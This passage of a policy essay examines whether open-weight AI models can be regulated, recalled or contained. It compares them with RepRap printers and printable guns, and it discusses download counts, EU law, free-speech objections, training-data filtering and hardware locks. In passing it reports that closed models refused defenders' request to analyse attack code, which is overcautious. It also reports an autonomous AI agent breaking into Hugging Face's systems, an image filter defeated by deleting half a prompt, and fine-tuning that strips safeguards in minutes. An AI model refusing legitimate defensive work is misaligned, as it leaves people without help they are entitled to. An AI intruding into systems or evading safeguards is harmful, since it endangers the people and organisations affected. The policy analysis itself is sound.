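The EU ban extends to some general image generators, which the British definition leaves out. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to make the forbidden images, and also systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. These can include removing images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The precautions must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant technical changes.

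Microsoft's Mage-Flow shows how this might apply to open weights. Its filter failed when a user deleted half of a description. The resulting picture showed an imaginary woman, so the ban on non-consensual images would not have covered it. But if an image-editing model's filter failed as easily with a photograph of a real person, its publisher would have trouble arguing that the precautions were adequate.

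When users find a way around the safeguards, the provider must correct the fault as far as is reasonable for that system, and the regulation expressly takes into account how the provider released it, including as open source. The EU therefore seems to accept that a publisher of weights cannot repair copies that others already have. Open-source publishers must still follow the ban, because the Act's general exclusion for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out.

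It is less clear whether the ban applies to weights posted without software. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writing for a Swedish internet-freedom group, thinks it can cover someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished undressing tool, but doubts that it covers distributing weights in the same way. The British bill avoided this problem by including electronic information in its definition.

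Alexandersson also writes that private individuals may no longer use AI for this purpose. This seems to conflict with the definition of a deployer, which excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law may still forbid such use, and the regulation allows prosecution. But the EU ban itself probably gives a private user less reason to delete a model than a possession offence would.

### The free-speech objection

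In the United States, opponents could challenge controls on published weights as violations of the First Amendment right to free speech. Their main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued because the State Department would not let him publish an encryption program. According to Rozenshtein (2024), *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, an appeals court sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas the way mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

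A July 2024 essay in Lawfare extends this reasoning to language models, arguing that they model expressive activity and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Rozenshtein replies that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret by reading, and they mainly serve to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone. If that were enough to make the padlock speech, every object would count as speech about itself.

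The padlock argument is convincing when applied to people who download a model to run it, but weaker when applied to researchers who exchange weights to study how a model works. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect some uses of a model and some people who publish weights as a protest.

Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them in some cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* regards AI systems as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. The Third Circuit's decision on printable guns also favours the government, because it treated code as inherently functional.

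*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

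A possession ban would also raise a constitutional problem. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish people merely for keeping obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession of child sexual abuse images because of the harm to the children in them. Under these precedents, a ban on possessing models adapted to make such images would be more likely to survive than a ban on possessing general models. But the government might still have to show that the adapted models harm real children even when the images are synthetic.

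## How hardware designs and model weights differ

Police enforcing a possession ban, or a publisher carrying out a recall, would have to find the copies people had made. A Darwin printer was a half-metre cube on a workbench, while a language model can be stored on a laptop among thousands of other files. Printable guns fall in between, because the design is a file but the gun is an object.

| | RepRap printer | Printable gun | Open-weight model |
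|---|---|---|---|
| What people copy | Design files, then a machine built from them | Design files, then a gun printed from them | Weight files, which already contain the model |
| Cost and time per copy | €350 to €500 in materials; about 60 hours of printing, then assembly | Almost nothing for the file; plastic and printing time for each gun | Almost nothing; minutes for a small model, about three hours for 1.4 terabytes on a fast connection |
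| Skill | Assembling and adjusting a machine | Operating a 3D printer | Downloading a file; running servers for the largest models |
| Parts or chips needed | Motors, electronics, steel rods | A 3D printer | A home computer for small models; many accelerators for the largest |
| Visibility of use | Sales of electronics kits gave a rough count | Police recover some of the guns | None on a private machine; a cloud company can watch its customers |
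| Repair and ageing | Parts wear out, but a RepRap can print many of its spares | The gun wears out, the file does not | No wear, but file formats go out of date |
| Who can improve it | Anyone who can edit a design | Anyone who can edit a design | Many people can fine-tune it; few can train a successor |

### From a file to something that works

Building a RepRap printer took money for materials and hours of printing as well as the design files. These requirements slowed its spread, and they would also have made a recall more lasting, because an owner who had handed in a printer would have needed several hundred euros and a good deal of work to replace it. Someone who deletes a model's weights can download them again the same evening if a copy is still online.

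The design file for a 3D-printed gun spreads as easily as model weights, but printing each gun takes plastic and time on a printer. New York and California hope to block the printing step by regulating printers. The equivalent step for a model is running it, which takes chips.

One skilled person can do the work for many others, which makes each user's skill less important for a recall. Bits From Bytes and MakerBot sold kits to people who could not make their own brackets, and llama.cpp let people run LLaMA on a laptop without writing the software themselves.

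Use of a model is harder to track than use of a printer. The RepRap team could estimate the number of machines from sales of electronics kits, but people can copy a model without buying anything. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can't centrally monitor open-weight models, and that researchers struggle to find out how far the models have spread.

Researchers have some tools for recognising a model under another name. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models come from separate training runs. A hosting site could use these to find fine-tuned versions of a recalled model, which a search for identical files would miss, but they would not help with a copy on a private disk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares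 such methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to adopt the methods.

Wear would not have taken the printers out of use either. A Mendel typically ran for several hundred hours without going wrong, and Jones and colleagues did not consider repair a problem because spare parts were so easy to make, though an owner would still have had to buy new motors and electronics. Weights don't wear out at all. The software that runs them changes, but once one volunteer converts an old model to a new format, everyone else can use the converted copy.

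The last row of the table favours the publisher of a model. A RepRap user who disliked a bracket could open the design file and redraw it, and users' improvements soon went into Mendel. Nobody can edit billions of weights by hand. People can fine-tune a model with little computing power, but training a new one from scratch takes far more. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report by the hosting site, says that in 2026 most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were built on Chinese ones. A few Chinese companies could therefore slow other people's progress by keeping their next models closed, which Bowyer's team could not have done by 2010. But the companies still could not withdraw the models that others were already building on.

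### How fast models spread

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 11 July 2025. *Kimi K2 by Moonshot AI Gains Global Attention*, an article on the minor site OnlineTooler, reports that its download count rose from 76,000 on a Friday to 145,000 by the following Monday. The article credits these numbers to Hugging Face. The count nearly doubled in three days, while the number of RepRaps took about three months to double even at the fastest estimate for the whole period.

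*Four weeks of open weights* (2026) gives download counts as of 16 July 2026 for models released over the previous month. Download figures for a model's first week are otherwise scarce.

| Model | Publisher | Weights | Days since release | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited-OCR | Baidu | 3.3 billion | 27 | 1,850,000 |
| Ornith-1.0-35B | DeepReinforce | 35 billion | 25 | 1,140,000 |
| Bonsai-27B | Prism ML | 27 billion | 12 | 633,000 |
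| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 753 billion | 30 | 513,000 |
| Hy3 | Tencent | 299 billion | 14 | 11,800 |

The counts cover only each model's main page. A compressed version of Ornith, on a separate page, had another 1.79 million downloads, more than the original. To withdraw Ornith after 25 days, the publisher would have had to take down both pages, and by then the two versions had almost three million downloads in total.

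Hy3 shows that model weights do not always spread quickly. It had been out for half as long as the much larger GLM-5.2, but had only about one fortieth as many downloads. If Tencent had found a fault in Hy3 after two weeks, it would have had far fewer holders to worry about than Z.AI would have had with GLM-5.2.

### Why a download is not a copy

Nobody knows how many holders any of these models has, because download counts measure requests for files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files, including requests by programs. The report tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and found that cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Some of that growth came from automated testing, bots and repeated requests.

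*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download history, uses a stricter count that allows each user only one download of a model per day. But a program that fetches the same model every morning still adds about 30 downloads a month, even though it leaves only one copy. The study gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests load OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses.

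The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare them. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users in 2025. The downloads come to more than 100 per user, so people can't have made most of them by hand.

The download count can also be too low. Lambert and Brand note that a company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand servers adds only one download. The count also omits copies from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. A popular model probably has far fewer holders than downloads, but the number of holders can't be reliably calculated from the number of downloads.

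Derivatives of a model are easier to count than derivatives of a hardware design, at least when their makers name the original model. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Users added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, they would publish about 4,000 more in the 14 business days a copyright owner has to file suit after a takedown is contested.

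That total covers many separate models, so recalling one would involve fewer derivatives. But volunteers made most of the derivatives. Of 28,531 Qwen versions in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, Alibaba's team had published only 54, according to The AI Wire. If Alibaba had deleted its own files, almost all of these versions would have stayed online.

### If nearly everyone deleted their copy

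Suppose a publisher could reach everyone who has a copy and ask them to delete it. If each of the *N* holders independently complies with probability 0.99, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Holders | Chance that no copy survives | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

A 99 percent compliance rate is a generous assumption. If each holder were only as likely to comply as the 65 percent rate for American consumer recalls, the chance of removing every copy from ten holders would be about 1 percent.

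The uncertainty about downloads matters less once a model is popular. The chance of removing every copy is practically zero whether GLM-5.2 has 5,000 holders or 500,000. For a 50 percent chance of removing every copy from 100,000 holders, each holder would need to be about 99.9993 percent likely to comply.

A recall is more likely to succeed for an obscure model. The AI Wire reports that 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Many of these must have only a few holders, and some may have none besides the publisher. Complete removal of such a model is possible, though the publisher could not confirm it.

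People who hold copies don't decide independently whether to delete them. A new criminal law might frighten thousands of people into deleting at once, and a hosting company can remove many copies with one decision. Both would make complete removal more likely than the formula implies. But some people save a model because they expect it to disappear, as the volunteers who archived Civitai's models did. If even one person is certain to keep a copy, the chance of complete removal is zero.

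### How quickly copies would return

An incomplete recall might still be useful if the surviving copies took a long time to spread again. If 99 percent of copies vanished, the number left would have to grow a hundredfold to recover, which takes about 6.6 doublings, since 2<sup>6.6</sup> is about 100.

A government that seized 99 percent of RepRap printers in 2010 would have substantially delayed their spread. At RepRap's average of one doubling every three months, the number of printers would have taken about 20 months to recover. If it had doubled every four to seven months, which is plausible for the period after the first replication, recovery would have taken between two and four years.

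A model with 2.8 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 1.4 terabytes. If each holder sends one copy at a time over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and each recipient then does the same, the number of copies doubles every 11,200 seconds, or just over three hours, so 6.6 doublings take about 21 hours. Kimi K3's actual files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison, and would need about 23 hours. For a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 gigabytes, the number of copies could recover in under four minutes.

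These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because the printer's rate is based on what people did, while the model's rate is based only on connection speed. A fairer comparison would use physical limits for both. If a Mendel printed parts without stopping and people assembled each new machine instantly, 6.6 doublings would take about 16 days. The model would then recover about 18 times faster than the printer, instead of 700 times faster.

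With both printers and model weights, finding the next user takes longer than making the copy. Somebody has to want the model, hear that a copy exists and find the person who has it. This can still happen quickly. After Microsoft removed WizardLM-2, a copy was on Hugging Face within about a day of the release. Hosting sites also mean that the number of copies doesn't have to grow by doubling, since thousands of people can download from one page at the same time. When Meta shut off the link to LLaMA in 2023, a single upload to Cloudflare made the models available to everyone again.

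In practice, the authorities would have to act more often to recall a model than to recall a printer. They could have seized printers once and waited months before checking again, but they would have to search for copies of a model every day for as long as anyone still wanted it.

### What it takes to run a copy

Someone who has the files of a very large model still needs expensive hardware to use it. To answer at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of the accelerators that do the calculations. A 1.4-terabyte model needs 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each just to hold the weights, and each conversation takes up more memory. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 each, 18 accelerators would cost about $450,000, not including the servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3.

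Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, is the same size as its predecessor, with 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, notes that its files are about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards essentially cannot run even the 4-bit version.

A model with 7 billion weights needs at most 14 gigabytes, so it fits on one consumer graphics card. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The AI Wire reports that, across all types of model on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion weights account for only 1 percent of downloads.

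A shortage of chips therefore limits who can run the most capable models, which a government would have most reason to recall, but it has no effect on most of the copies in circulation. Those who can run the most capable models on their own equipment are mainly companies, universities and governments, which are easier to identify than hobbyists and have more to lose by breaking the law. Others can rent the equipment, but the data-centre company can refuse them.

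Compression is easing this limit. Prism ML's Bonsai-27B stores its weights at just over 1 bit each, which shrinks a 54-gigabyte model to 3.9 gigabytes. *Four weeks of open weights* reports that the compressed model keeps about 90 percent of the original's test scores and runs on a laptop at about 44 tokens a second. If the same method worked as well on a model with 2.8 trillion weights, that model would fit on five accelerators instead of 18.

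The AI Wire reports that volunteers have already converted models of up to about 2.8 trillion weights for llama.cpp. That program can also use a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower, so a patient user with one well-equipped workstation might get answers from a compressed copy, though too slowly for most purposes. The limit most restricts people who need many answers quickly, such as a criminal group running thousands of automated attacks.

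### How releases fade

People stop using most open releases because something better comes along. Nobody had to forbid builders from starting another Darwin, because they had little reason to once they could make the cheaper and better Mendel.

Language models fall out of use faster than hardware designs. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4 percent of the text that OpenRouter processed with open models. Lambert and Brand found that this share had fallen to zero a year later. Their data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some customers probably still used Llama, but most had stopped.

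People and programs kept downloading Llama models while the models' share on OpenRouter was disappearing. Cumulative downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2026 dated from 2022, and none from 2026. Developers usually choose a recent model for a new project, but software that already works keeps loading the old one.

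Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular after Runway withdrew the original in August 2024. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks the models that users posted between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, behind DeepSeek-R1, and another came fifth.

The UK AI Security Institute says that stopping downloads can slow a harmful model's spread and that releasing a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. A replacement should work on users who want the best tool, but less well on those who want the old model because it lacks the new one's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images, and an offender who has such a model would gain nothing from a replacement that refuses to make them.

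Obsolescence also leaves the capability in place, since a model usually becomes obsolete when another does the same work better. A Mendel could make whatever a Darwin could. If people worry that a model helps with hacking, a successor that is better at programming may well help more.

### Filtering what a model learns

A publisher has the most control before release, when there is only one copy to change. It can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns from it. Any effect this has carries over to every later copy, including those the publisher could never find.

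In October 2026, Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro amid concern that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). It removed cyberattack material from the training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls it unusual for a company to describe at a launch how it deliberately reduced such an ability.

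Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test. But the previous model, K3, had scored only 33 percent, so the release still gave people a much better hacking tool than they had before.

The filter probably had a limited effect because of its timing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the filter seems to have applied only to the later training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking was already in the weights. K3 is also public, so a well-funded group could train it further without the filter, though matching Moonshot's computing power would be expensive.

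Experiments suggest that filtering harmful material out of the training data works better than adding defences afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered a language model's original training data, then tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, which fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo in minutes. Filtering did not noticeably damage the model's other abilities.

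Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that its filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training but also removed many harmless documents. The model could answer few questions about biological threats unless somebody supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Another team found that a filter on the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and poorly for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any kind of text.

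Hacking is a hard case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attack code, the models refused, so the staff used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The AI Wire. A model with no knowledge of attacks might have been useless to them.

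Even good resistance to fine-tuning may make misuse harder without preventing it. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable training examples, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Publishers can measure this weakness by attacking their own model before they release it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering and tests with full access to the weights the two most important precautions. If a test goes badly, the publisher can still withhold the model, whereas a recall comes after others already have copies.

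### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model as a service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot has done this twice. It ran K3 as a closed service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and it introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. It published both on schedule.

Developers have tried staged release, but Moonshot's two cases provide little evidence about whether it prevents harm, because Moonshot did not report finding anything that made it reconsider. Eleven days is also a short time to discover misuse. Staged release protects the public only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage, and a company that has announced a date will be reluctant to miss it.

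Control over a model also depends on withholding its weights. Meta restricted LLaMA to approved researchers but gave them the complete weights, and the restriction lasted about a week.

Split deployment opens a model partly by letting users run some of its layers on their own computers while the developer keeps the rest on a server. The developer could still withdraw the model by shutting down the server, because nobody can run the complete model without it. But the two parts have to exchange data for every word or part of a word, which makes the model slow. In tests on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct the hidden part when it was only a small share of the model. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty of reconstruction changes for large models.

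### Tying weights to particular hardware

Some researchers propose hardware locking, in which a model would run only on a secure chip that had certified it. Anyone could copy the weights, but each new user would need a chip that a supplier could refuse to sell. This would give a publisher or government the kind of control that RepRap's designers avoided when they ruled out inkjet heads.

Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking would help except in niche uses. Locking needs specialised chips that smaller developers may not be able to afford, and someone would have to maintain the system as models and equipment change. And if one person extracted the unlocked weights, that copy would spread like any other.

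A related idea uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would publish encrypted weights and keep the only means of preparing questions for them. If the developer stopped preparing questions, every copy would become useless at once. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

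Neither lock has yet proved practical for a leading model. Casper and colleagues also note that a model with such a lock would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because users could not run all of it independently. They see both locks as possible steps before a full release. A developer who later published ordinary weights would give up the lock.
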